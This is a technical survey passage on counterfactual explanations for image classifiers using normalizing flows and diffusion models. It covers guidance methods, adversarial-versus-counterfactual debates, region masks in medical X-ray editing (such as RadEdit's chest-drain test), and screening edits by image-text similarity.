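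Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, a method by Dombrowski and colleagues, searches the codes of a normalizing flow. A flow is an exactly invertible generator, so every image has a code that is easy to compute. But the code has as many dimensions as the image, so the generator's Jacobian J does not exclude any direction completely. Suppose real images fill a layer of thickness δ around the manifold. A well-trained flow maps an ordinary range of codes into that layer, so a unit change in the code moves the image only about δ in a perpendicular direction. A gradient step in the code multiplies the image gradient by Jᵀ and then by J, which scales its perpendicular part by about δ². The theoretical guarantee is that the step comes to lie along the manifold as δ goes to zero.

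In the linear example, the perpendicular directions account for about 1% of the rise in score when δ = 0.01, but half of it when δ = 0.1. So the guarantee holds only if the layer is thin and the flow has learned the layer's shape accurately.

Even then, a path can leave the data. A generator gives some output for every code, including codes unlike any used in training. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) trained a flow on points from a wavy surface in three dimensions, with the points in the middle removed, and searched its codes for counterfactuals. The flow represented the hole poorly, and the paths went straight through it. The researchers also trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data into codes and decodes them. Ordinary gradient steps among its codes strayed from the data too.

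Their remedy is to make such codes expensive to reach. The decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which is constructed to grow large far from the training codes. The researchers measure distance in the latent space with

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the mean and the uncertainty, and they multiply each gradient by M⁻¹ before taking a step. Where the uncertainty rises steeply, M is large and the step in that direction is small. Without the uncertainty term, this is the projection without rescaling described above. Pegios and colleagues describe the protection as soft, since a path can still cross a gap if the classifier's gradient leaves it little choice.

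They tested the method on census records, with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 150 steps, the average distance from the data was 0.41 for ordinary search and 0.05 for their method, and both changed the classifier's prediction for at least 97% of people. Their tests on real data used tables with 10 to 13 columns. Computing M for an image generator is much more demanding, and these results do not show how well the method would work on images.

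For images, much depends on which latent space the search uses. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) tried a gradient search over the codes of a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, without the diffusion steps, and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This is probably because such an autoencoder learns to reproduce all sorts of pictures in fine detail, so its codes can also represent a photograph with a faint pattern added. The diffusion model therefore has to restrict the search to realistic images.

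### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

Diffusion-based methods usually add some noise to the photograph, then remove it step by step, using the target classifier's gradient to guide each step. The noise erases fine detail, so the denoiser can generate new content. But the target classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy image is mostly uninformative.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a method called DiME that always shows the classifier a clean image. At each step t, DiME runs the denoiser all the way from the current noisy image z_t to a clean image x_t. It computes the classifier's loss on x_t, together with a penalty for looking different from the original. Computing the gradient back through all the denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME uses the approximation

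∇L(z_t) ≈ (1/√α_t) ∇L(x_t)

where α_t is the share of the image's variance that survives at noise level t. The method starts at step 60, so it needs about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the denoising network per explanation.

The researchers compared variants by how often the edited face changed the classifier's answer:

| Source of the guidance | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Classifier's gradient on the noisy image | 19.7% |
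| Classifier's gradient on the original photograph, reused at every step | 70.0% |
| Classifier's gradient on a freshly denoised image (DiME) | 97.9% |

The clean image clearly matters, but a change in the classifier's prediction can still come from an adversarial perturbation. DiME approximates the transposed Jacobian of the denoising process with a single number. The Jacobian would remove the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data manifold. Without it, that part enters the noisy image at full strength. DiME relies on the remaining denoising steps to erase it, but few steps remain for anything added near the end.

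Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the Jacobian back. Their method, ACE, starts from an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but passes the image through a filter F before the classifier sees it. The filter adds a little noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. ACE looks for the x′ that minimises

L(F(x′); y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where L is the classifier's loss for the wanted class y′. If the filter erases a faint pattern, that pattern cannot affect the classifier's score, so the attack gains nothing by adding it. The gradient of the first term is J_Fᵀ∇L, where J_F is the filter's Jacobian, and the multiplication removes whatever is perpendicular to the images that the filter can produce. This is the same projection as in a latent search. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) likewise describes the filter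 as confining the image to the manifold of the training images.

Too little noise leaves the adversarial pattern in place, while too much lets the denoiser redraw the photograph and perhaps change its class. For faces, Jeanneret and his co-authors used 5 noise steps out of 50. They still found unnatural artefacts in the images taken directly from the attack, and the filter sometimes changed the hair in an edit meant to change the smile. A final stage restores the original pixels outside a mask.

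Their published comparisons test that final stage and not the filter, but one result is relevant to the filter. They passed the finished smile edits through the diffusion model again. When the model used the same coarse steps as in the attack, 99.97% of the images still got the wanted label. When it used its full set of finer steps, 93.37% did. They expected a drop, because the attack had optimised the images for the coarse steps. So about one edit in fifteen depended on the exact version of the filter. An attack on a classifier behind a filter can exploit weaknesses in the filter as well as in the classifier.

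### Borrowing a gradient from a robust classifier

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found that denoising alone was not enough for ImageNet classifiers. Their method, DVCE, estimates the clean image in one step instead of running the whole denoising process. When guided by an ordinary classifier, it raised the score for the new class but made hardly any visible change. In one example, the classifier labelled an image "weevil" with 99% confidence, although it still looked like the original ladybird.

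DVCE therefore combines the ordinary classifier being explained with an adversarially robust one, which is trained on deliberately perturbed images and so becomes less sensitive to faint patterns. The robust classifier's gradient tends to point towards changes that people can recognise. Explaining the robust classifier alone would seldom be enough, because robust classifiers are usually less accurate and developers seldom deploy them.

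Let v be the target classifier's gradient and w the robust classifier's gradient, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction on the 30° cone around v that lies closest to w:

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v, rescaled to length 1. Since u is always within 30° of v, a small enough step along u raises the target classifier's score.

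The evidence that the cone improves explanations consists of example pictures, in which the combined gradient produces a recognisable weevil. Augustin and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. But the target classifier in that comparison was itself robust, so DVCE did not use the cone.

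The objection to the cone is that the visible change may reflect the robust classifier rather than the target classifier. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients for 100 images at 100 time steps each. It was above 60° in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE uses the cone at almost every step. Such large angles are expected because two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When they removed the target classifier and followed the robust one alone, the images were much the same. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) likewise states that DVCE's explanation follows mainly the robust model when the gradients differ strongly.

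The formula for u helps to explain how both sides can be right. Most of u lies along v, so the target classifier's score does rise. But following v alone gave almost no visible change, so what a person sees must come largely from w⊥. Because w⊥ is perpendicular to v by construction, it adds nothing to the score in any single small step. Over many steps the parts along v and w⊥ can interact, so the weevil's visible features may still affect the score, but the picture does not establish that they do.

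Suppose the target classifier recognises weevils by the leaves they sit on, and the robust classifier recognises them by their long snouts. DVCE could then add a snout, and a researcher would conclude that the target classifier uses the snout and miss its reliance on leaves.

Guidance from a robust classifier can also confound comparisons between classifiers. Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to turn a mosque into a stupa and a church for three ImageNet classifiers with different designs. For all three, the edits mainly changed the roofs and towers, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers rely on these features. But the same robust classifier helped guide all the edits, so the agreement may come from it.

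### Consensus guidance

Farid and colleagues wanted to avoid the extra classifier. Their method, LDCE, uses the fact that a diffusion model that can follow a class name or prompt contains a classifier of its own. The model can predict the noise with the class name c or without it, and the difference between the two predictions indicates how to make the image look more like c. In terms of probabilities,

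∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

The target classifier's gradient estimates the same quantity, so LDCE compares the two at each position in the latent grid. It keeps the target classifier's gradient where the angle between them is at most a chosen threshold, such as 45°, and sets it to zero elsewhere.

On ImageNet, LDCE's filter improved the FID from 21.70 to 14.03, but the share of images that got the wanted label fell from 98.4% to 83.1%. Many of the edits that no longer worked were probably adversarial, but some may have shown genuine shortcuts, because the filter removes any part of the gradient that conflicts with what the diffusion model has learned about the class. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that the diffusion model does not associate with them, the filter will tend to delete the watermark from the explanation. It keeps shortcuts that both models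 have learned, such as the grass under lawn mowers.

The better FID also doesn't show that the edits reveal what the target classifier uses. Edits that match what the generator has learned about a class will look more like typical pictures of it whether or not they reveal this. Farid and colleagues point out that the filter only selects among the target classifier's own gradients and never replaces them. This is an advantage over DVCE, but the diffusion model still determines which gradients remain. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model's social biases can make an explanation misleading. They also report distorted faces and bodies, which they attribute mostly to the diffusion model.

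### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making edits faster and more local. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several successors to DiME. One of them, FastDiME, replaces the full denoising run with a one-step estimate of the clean image, which saves time but gives the classifier a poorer image and can make its gradients unstable. Others restrict the edit to chosen regions.

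FiRe adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph and repeatedly improves the noisy image at that level, instead of moving from high noise to low noise. A newer kind of generator, Pixel Mean Flow, predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step. Because there is only one step, FiRe can compute the exact gradient back to the noisy image, including the Jacobian that DiME had to leave out. It produced 1,000 explanations for a smile classifier in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest recent competitor.

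FiRe weakens the guidance as the target class becomes more probable and stops once the probability reaches a threshold. This avoids needless changes, but it brings back a problem that Jeanneret and his co-authors found when they stopped DiME early. Most of those images had only just crossed the decision boundary and contained features of both classes, which made them hard to interpret. FiRe's results therefore depend heavily on how high the researcher sets the threshold.

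*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model. The classifier predicts nameable concepts, such as a beard or an open mouth, and then predicts the class from them. Users can switch a concept on or off, and the model redraws the image to match. Because the built-in classifier is trained on noisy images, guidance doesn't require a separate classifier that can handle noise. But the edit reflects what the built-in classifier has learned, so someone auditing an existing classifier would still have to show that it responds to the same concept.

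*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* keeps the target classifier's gradient but discards the part that falls on the background. This removes adversarial patterns from the background, but also any evidence that the classifier relies on it.

### Spurious variation along the manifold

All these methods try to remove the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Bender and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a classifier's score can also vary erratically along the manifold. A search for the smallest change that flips the answer may find a small local dip in the score that is a poor guide to the classifier's general behavior. The explanation would then mislead even if every image along the way could be a real photograph.

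An invented example in one dimension shows how this happens. Let t measure how far a smile has faded, and let the classifier's smile score be

f(t) = 1 − t + 0.3 sin(40t)

The overall trend, 1 − t, reaches zero at t = 1, when the smile is gone. But the ripple first pushes the score below zero at about t = 0.73, so the smallest change that flips the answer leaves about a quarter of the smile in place. A viewer might conclude that the classifier is very strict about what counts as a smile.

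The ripple also misdirects the search. The trend has a slope of −1, but the ripple's slope ranges from −12 to +12. At t = 0 the total slope is +11, so a search that follows the gradient downhill moves the wrong way, towards a broader smile. It stops at a nearby local minimum with a score of 0.74 and never changes the answer. Averaging the score over one full period of the ripple would remove the sine term and leave the trend.

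Bender and colleagues apply the same idea to images. Averaging the classifier's gradient over the neighbourhood of each image would take far too much computation, so they train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the training images, including adversarially perturbed images and blends of two photographs. They also build the surrogate from smoother functions. The search follows the surrogate's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model as in ACE, and stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

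To detect flips that depend on local quirks, the researchers trained another copy of the classifier in the same way from a different random start. They counted a flip as non-adversarial if the edited image also changed this copy's prediction. They then removed one part of their method at a time and tested it on synthetic images of a square on a plain background. The full method flipped every image, and 96.1% of the flips were non-adversarial. Without the diffusion filter, it flipped 48.5% of the images, and only 41.4% of those flips were non-adversarial. Without the surrogate, it flipped 2% of the images, much like the search that gets stuck in the one-dimensional example.

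They also compared methods on two ordinary face classifiers, one for smiling and one for blond hair:

| Method | Smile: flipped | Smile: non-adversarial | Blond: flipped | Blond: non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.1% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 52.3% |
| Smoothed surrogate | 81.0% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 97.8% |

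The order of the three older methods fits how they compute the gradient. ACE computes it through the whole filter, DiME skips the Jacobian, and FastDiME skips it too and gives the classifier a rougher image. For blond hair, nearly half of FastDiME's flips did not carry over to the copy.

The measure probably favours the surrogate method, however. That method searches with one network trained to imitate the classifier, and a second network trained the same way evaluates the result. The two networks may share quirks that the original classifier lacks. ACE still scores higher on smiles, so this advantage is not decisive. The researchers also report results for classifiers with planted shortcuts, where the right explanation is known.

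A surrogate could also introduce its own biases, as DVCE's robust classifier does. The risk is smaller because the surrogate is trained on the target classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones. It should therefore reproduce a shortcut that affects many training images, but it may miss one that affects only a few.

### Whether an adversarial example is an explanation

Some researchers question whether adversarial examples should be excluded at all. An adversarial example correctly shows that the classifier's answer would have changed if the pixels had been slightly different, and Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual requires little more than that.

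Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are closely related. For a classifier that is approximately linear around the input, they proved that Wachter's method gives the same result as two well-known adversarial attacks when the settings match. All three take the step (m/‖w‖²)w from the linear example. They also compared a counterfactual method that searches a generator's codes with an attack that does the same. These two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and encoder and the user hasn't ruled out changing any features. In experiments on lending and criminal justice data, the counterfactuals and adversarial examples from these two methods were more alike than those from other pairs of methods.

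This result is a problem for definitions that use realism to separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An attack's output that stays among probable images is a counterfactual explanation under the density threshold of Vaeth and colleagues, even if the attack's inventors call it an adversarial example. The result also supports Bender and colleagues' point that a search confined to the manifold can still return an adversarial example.

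Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise two other ways to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Freiesleben treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactual explanations and finds that the two fields differ in their aims, formulations and uses. On this view, an adversarial example still counts as a counterfactual explanation, but it may be a poor one for a particular purpose. Browne and Swift look for the difference in the meaning of the network's internal representations. Their approach would require researchers to interpret what changes inside the classifier, which they cannot determine from the distance between two images or from the images' realism.

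Freiesleben's emphasis on purpose applies well to the linear example. An attacker can use the 10,000 perpendicular weights to fool the classifier, but those weights do not explain why it gives two real photographs different scores, because real photographs do not differ in those directions.

The harder case is a faint pattern that occurs in real images, which a classifier can use even if people cannot see it. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that adversarial noise contains meaningful changes, but object that people learn nothing from changes they cannot see. But suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a faint grain in its images, and most of that hospital's patients have tumours. A classifier could learn to diagnose tumours from the grain. ACE's filter removes fine detail by design, so it would tend to erase the grain along with the adversarial noise, and the explanation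 would omit the feature that decides the diagnosis.

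## Restricting which parts of the image the generator may change

An edit can stay on the data manifold and still change several things at once. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that a recent counterfactual method edited until an ImageNet classifier labelled it "bulbul", another bird. The result looks realistic and close to the original. But the method changed the bird's head, its feathers, the branch's texture and the copyright caption, so nobody can tell which change altered the label.

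A mask can narrow this down. It is a grid of ones and zeros, the size of the image, that marks where the generator may make changes. Sobieski and colleagues define a region-constrained counterfactual as a realistic image x that gets the wanted label and satisfies

(1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x*

where x* is the original, R is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every pixel outside the region therefore keeps its original value. They made one version of the jay with changes only to the head and another with changes only to the body. The classifier labelled both "bulbul", so a change to either part is enough.

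Masks also let a researcher measure whether two changes interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new head raises the bulbul score by 2, the new body raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5. The extra 2 points come from the combination. This works only if the third image contains the same head and body as the first two, because a new search over both regions could produce different ones.

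A mask narrows the cause of a changed score to one region of the image, but does not identify which change within that region was responsible. The jay's new head may differ from the old one in colour, beak shape and texture introduced by the generator, and the classifier may be responding to any of these.

### A collapsed lung and its chest drain

Correlated changes can hide a dangerous shortcut in a medical classifier. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that appears on an X-ray as two thin white lines. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% show a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier trained on this collection can score well by detecting drains.

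One way to test whether a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax is to remove the pneumothorax from an X-ray, leave the drain, and see whether the classifier still predicts pneumothorax. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) first tried this with LANCE, an earlier method that edits the whole image according to a text prompt. Given the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal X-ray, LANCE removed the pneumothorax but also removed the drain and reduced the contrast. A classifier that detects only drains would correctly predict "no pneumothorax" for this image, so the test would not reveal the shortcut.

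When LANCE removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays, it also altered the markers that label the patient's left or right side. A classifier can use these markers to recognise where an X-ray came from.

### How RadEdit uses two masks

RadEdit is a method for making such edits without losing the drain. It uses an edit mask for the area that should change and a keep mask for the area that must not. The rest of the image belongs to neither mask.

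The method begins with inversion. It makes a series of noisy copies of the X-ray, from x̂₁ (slightly noisy) to x̂_T (almost pure noise), and draws the noise for each copy independently. For each step t, it then computes the random part z_t that would take the denoising process exactly from one copy to the next cleaner one:

z_t = (x̂_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the denoiser's prediction of the next copy, and σ_t is the size of the random part. Starting from x̂_T and adding the same z_t at each step reproduces the original X-ray if the prompt stays the same. This procedure is called DDPM inversion. The older alternative, DDIM inversion, runs a deterministic sampler backwards, and edits based on it can change the shape, size or position of structures unrelated to the request.

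RadEdit then denoises again with the new prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u), and the method combines the two:

ε = ε_u + w · m_edit ⊙ (ε_c − ε_u)

The weight w is set to 15, which is high enough to remove the disease completely. Since m_edit is zero outside the edit mask, the prompt directly affects only the area inside it.

After each step, RadEdit restores the area inside the keep mask from the noisy copy of the original at the same noise level:

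x_{t−1} ← m_keep ⊙ x̂_{t−1} + (1 − m_keep) ⊙ x_{t−1}

If the network has started to erase the drain, this operation puts it back before the next step. The restoration comes last, so the keep mask takes precedence wherever the two masks overlap.

Outside both masks, the network denoises without the prompt and can adjust the image to fit the edit. DiffEdit, an earlier method, has no such area and restores everything outside its edit mask. Pérez-García and colleagues found that DiffEdit can leave sharp breaks at the edge of the mask, for example when adding consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid or tissue, which appears white and should partly hide the lung's border.

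For the pneumothorax test, the edit mask covered the pneumothorax and the keep mask covered the drain. The researchers filtered out poor edits with an image-text score and used the remaining images to show that a classifier relied on drains. For COVID-19, they had only boxes drawn around the signs of disease, so they kept everything outside the boxes, which left no free area outside both masks.

### The lung-border comparison

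To measure how well each method preserves anatomy, Pérez-García and colleagues added pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid that appears as a white haze, to X-rays of healthy lungs. The haze should not move the borders of the lungs. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel as lung or not lung, outlined the lungs in the edited images. The researchers compared its outlines with the correct ones for the original X-rays, using the Dice score:

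Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the two sets of lung pixels. As a percentage, 100 means perfect overlap. They also measured the distance between the outlines, for which lower is better.

| Images | Dice | Distance between outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 95.5 | 11.6 |
| LANCE with DDIM inversion | 78.9 | 65.1 |
| LANCE with DDPM inversion | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| RadEdit with DDIM inversion | 86.2 | 39.8 |
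| RadEdit with DDPM inversion | 93.9 | 22.8 |

Better inversion alone raised LANCE's Dice score by only 1.2 points. With masks, it added 7.7 points, and RadEdit's score came within 1.6 points of the score on the original X-rays. The distance between outlines still doubled, so the borders may have moved in places, or the haze may have made them harder for the network to find.

The test favours RadEdit in two ways. RadEdit's edit mask was the correct outline of the lungs, so the comparison shows only what it can achieve with an accurate mask. A method that added less haze would also score better, because the lung borders would be easier to see.

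### Searching for a counterfactual inside a region

RadEdit makes an edit that the researcher describes in words. Sobieski and colleagues instead let the target classifier guide the edit and restrict only its location. Their generator learned to fill in missing parts of photographs, and it starts from an image with noise only inside the permitted region. The classifier can therefore use the intact surroundings throughout the search. At each step, it also receives an estimate of the finished image, as in other diffusion methods.

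The region can come from an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output. Simply taking the highest-scoring pixels gives a scattered region, so the researchers divide the image into square cells, add up the scores in each, and keep the highest cells. For a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5% of the area then covered only the head. They also tried regions from a segmentation model prompted with the class name, and random shapes that had no connection with the classifier or the object. These are their results for turning zebras into sorrels (a type of horse) and back:

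| Region | FID | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the image, chosen by attribution | 9.5 | 97.4% |
| 30% of the image, chosen by attribution | 13.0 | 99.7% |
| Whole animal, found by segmentation | 32.8 | 98.9% |
| Random shapes, 10–20% of the image | 6.7 | 87.6% |
| Random shapes, 20–30% of the image | 7.8 | 92.2% |

DVCE, which has no region constraint, scored an FID of 33.1 and changed 57.8% of the labels.

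Sobieski and colleagues present the success with random shapes as a sign of their method's versatility, but it also weakens the conclusions researchers can draw from any single edit. If a search can change the label by editing almost any fifth of the picture, its success inside a chosen region is poor evidence that the classifier normally relies on that region. Some of the random shapes must have covered part of the animal, so they were not all irrelevant. The informative figure is the difference in success rate between the chosen region and random ones of similar size, which here is about ten percentage points or less.

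The random shapes also had the best FID. The researchers explain that these shapes often miss the influential pixels, so the method leaves much of the region unchanged. Unchanged pixels improve FID, which makes it a poor measure for comparing a masked method with an unmasked one. A variant called sFID reduces this bias by comparing the edited images with real images other than the ones that were edited.

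Some results with hand-drawn regions were surprising. Altering only a cat's paws, or only its snout, changed the classifier's answer from "cat" to "tiger", and altering only one of two cucumbers changed it from "cucumber" to "zucchini". In another test, the researchers confined the edit to a snake so that the generator could not alter the rest of the image. They recommend restricting edits this way to avoid known generator errors such as malformed hands, because a hand outside the editable region stays unchanged.

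### Masks that change during the edit

A fixed mask can be too rigid because the right region depends on how far the edit has progressed. A smile, for example, raises the corners of the mouth and also changes the cheeks. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a new mask at every denoising step. It selects the pixels where the target classifier's gradient on the current estimate of the clean image is largest, 5% of them for smiles and 10% for most other tasks, and lets the noisy image change only there. A smaller mask, usually half that size, limits which changes appear in the clean image given to the classifier at the next step.

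Zeng and colleagues adapted this idea for FiRe, which repeatedly improves an image at one noise level. A region selected at an early step stays editable at later steps, because a half-formed smile might otherwise disappear when the mask moves. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly restricts edits for a generator that operates on compressed images. It locates the region with Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from the classifier's internal activations, and keeps only the largest connected patch.

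All three groups tested their masks on smile edits, but MaskDiME used different face images from the other two, so the figures can be compared only within each method.

| Method | Mask | FID | Facial attributes changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | None | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100.0% |
| MaskDiME | Fixed | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7% |
| MaskDiME | Adaptive | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100.0% |
| FiRe, before its other controls | None | 19.13 | 2.95 | 95.2% |
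| FiRe, before its other controls | Adaptive | 3.97 | 1.44 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | Fixed | 3.40 | 1.57 | 93.7% |
| CLEAR | Adaptive | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

The most important measure for an explanation is how many attributes, such as beards or hair colour, differ after the edit. Using any kind of mask roughly halves this number. Making the mask adaptive reduces it much less, from 2.98 to 2.78 in MaskDiME and from 1.57 to 1.30 in CLEAR. The large improvement in MaskDiME's FID exaggerates the benefit.

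These masks also depend on good gradients. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on ImageNet, with its thousand classes, are noisy enough to put the mask in the wrong place. On each of three pairs of ImageNet classes, the grid-based regions of Sobieski and colleagues gave a better FID than MaskDiME (for example, 17.2 against 37.4 for cougars and cheetahs).

### Changes outside the mask and at its edge

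In a latent diffusion model, the mask applies only to the compressed grid, so the background still changes slightly when the decoder redraws the picture. *DinoLizer* (2025), a method for locating edited areas, treats this redrawn background as a third category, neither real nor newly generated. RadEdit also works on a compressed grid, so its keep mask protects the compressed representation of the drain but not its exact pixels.

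*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) compares ordinary edited images with versions in which the original pixels are restored outside the mask. For edits covering no more than 5% of the picture, detectors of generated images performed almost perfectly on the ordinary versions but no better than guessing on the restored ones, a drop of 44 percentage points, because they had been detecting the redrawn background rather than the edit. The background traces were much stronger in cluttered indoor scenes than in portraits, so a researcher who tests a mask only on faces may underestimate the problem.

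CLEAR removes the traces by pasting the original pixels back at the end. Without this step, its FID worsened from 2.18 to 3.52, but the share of changed labels stayed at 99.6%, so the smile classifier probably did not depend much on the traces. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* uses a slower method, adjusting the decoder for each photograph until it reproduces the background closely.

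Pasting guarantees an identical background, but as Zeng and colleagues point out, it does not show that the mask was in the right place or that the picture is continuous at the mask's edge. Generated pixels meet original pixels along a line that no real photograph contains. Even without pasting, *Order within Chaos* (2026) predicts, from a theoretical analysis, a sharp peak of artefacts at the boundary when an editor restores the unmasked part of the compressed grid at every step. RadEdit restores the area under its keep mask in the same way, so the outline of the drain may carry these artefacts. A null edit cancels them only if it uses the same masks and pasting.

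RadEdit softens the edge with its free area, and FiRe feathers the mask so that pixels near the boundary are a weighted mixture of generated and original values. Kelly and colleagues, who edit medical images without a generator, start with rectangular masks and then smooth the outline, because the rectangles can leave hard lines. Their algorithm smooths the image after the classifier has labelled it diseased, so it would be useful to run the classifier again on the smoothed image. If the label reverts, it may have depended on the hard lines.

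A researcher can also measure any seam at the edge of the mask. *MAGIC* (2025), which adds artificial defects to photographs of manufactured objects, reports how sharply brightness changes along that edge. The average was 5.59 for generated defects and 10.41 for real ones, which the paper takes as evidence against systematic seams. The figures rule out a hard line around most defects. But a real scratch has a sharp edge, so the lower average may mean that the generated defects are too blurred, which a classifier could also detect.

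### When a mask includes the wrong object or misses the cause

DiffEdit uses text prompts to find the region that an edit should change. Pérez-García and colleagues used it to find a pneumothorax in images that also contained a drain, and its masks had a Dice score of 18.4 against hand-drawn ones. Tuning the settings separately for each image, which requires the correct mask, raised the score only to 33.8. The automatic masks often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain. This reflects the same correlation between pneumothorax and drains that made LANCE erase the drain, so a mask derived from the generator offers little protection against correlations the generator has learned.

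A mask derived from the target classifier will probably cover the drain if the classifier relies on it, which can help reveal the shortcut. But because the same classifier chooses the region and guides the edit inside it, the resulting change of label is not an independent test of whether that region matters.

Hand-drawn masks depend on the researcher's guess about the cause. A researcher who expects a pneumothorax classifier to use the lungs may confine the search to them. The search will probably find some change in the lungs that alters the label, as it did with most random shapes. The researcher may then never learn that the classifier usually relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

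Masks are least useful for features that share the same pixels. RadEdit assumes that correlated features mostly do not overlap. Where a drain crosses a pneumothorax, the keep mask that protects the drain also preserves part of the pneumothorax. Make-up and skin texture overlap almost completely, so no mask can protect one while the generator changes the other. Some edits also move the boundaries between regions. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test a lung segmentation model on enlarged hearts, because a larger heart covers part of the lung and makes the original lung outline wrong.

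### Choosing a mask

A hand-drawn mask works well when a researcher suspects that the classifier relies on a specific feature with a distinct location, such as a drain or a beard, because the mask fixes the region before anyone sees how the classifier responds. For common objects, a segmentation model can draw the mask. Running the edit once without a mask shows what else the generator changes, and a second mask can mark those things as off-limits to the generator. The researcher should then repeat the search in other regions of similar size, because random shapes often succeed too.

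If the researcher doesn't already suspect a particular feature, a mask based on the classifier's gradients or an attribution map is a better start. The region it finds is a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by drawing the corresponding mask on new images. Researchers need to inspect every mask based on the generator's response to a prompt, especially where two features usually occur together.

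Features that cover the whole image, such as lighting, contrast or scanner grain, are best changed without a mask. Changing the grain in only part of an X-ray would leave two kinds of grain in the same image, which a single scanner would not normally produce.

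## Screening generated images and correcting for the wrong ones

A mask limits where a generator can make mistakes, but the generator can still make them inside the mask, so researchers screen the images. The fastest method is to compute a score from each image and its prompt, and the slowest is to ask several people what each image shows. Every method lets some wrong images through and discards some good ones, so researchers also have to work out how much the remaining errors and the screening itself could have changed the result.

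### Agreement between image and text

Image-text models such as CLIP are trained to give a picture and its description similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To screen an image generated from scratch, a program compares the image's embedding with the prompt's and discards the image if they differ too much. This works less well for edits, because an image that the editor failed to change may still match most of the new description.

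RadEdit's filter therefore compares the change in the image with the change in the text:

ΔI = E_I(edited image) − E_I(original image)

ΔT = E_T(new description) − E_T(original description)

S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

Here E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders. The score S, called directional similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pérez-García and colleagues used encoders from BioViL-T, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports, and discarded every edit that scored below 0.2. This left 628 edited X-rays with a chest drain and no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set had 16.

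A cut-off of 0.2 is lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 78° between the image change and the text change. If removing the pneumothorax moves the image embedding by 1 unit in the direction of the text change, and an unrequested change moves it by r units in a perpendicular direction, the score is 1/√(1 + r²). This stays above 0.2 until r reaches about 4.9, so an edit can pass even if the unrequested change is more than four times as large as the requested one. If the original report mentions the drain and the new description is of a normal X-ray, erasing the drain may even raise the score.

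The researchers acknowledge that the score is not suited to detecting artefacts from the rival editors LANCE and DiffEdit, such as moved lung borders and sharp breaks at the edge of a mask. Radiology reports don't describe such faults, so a model trained to match X-rays with reports gets little training signal for representing them.

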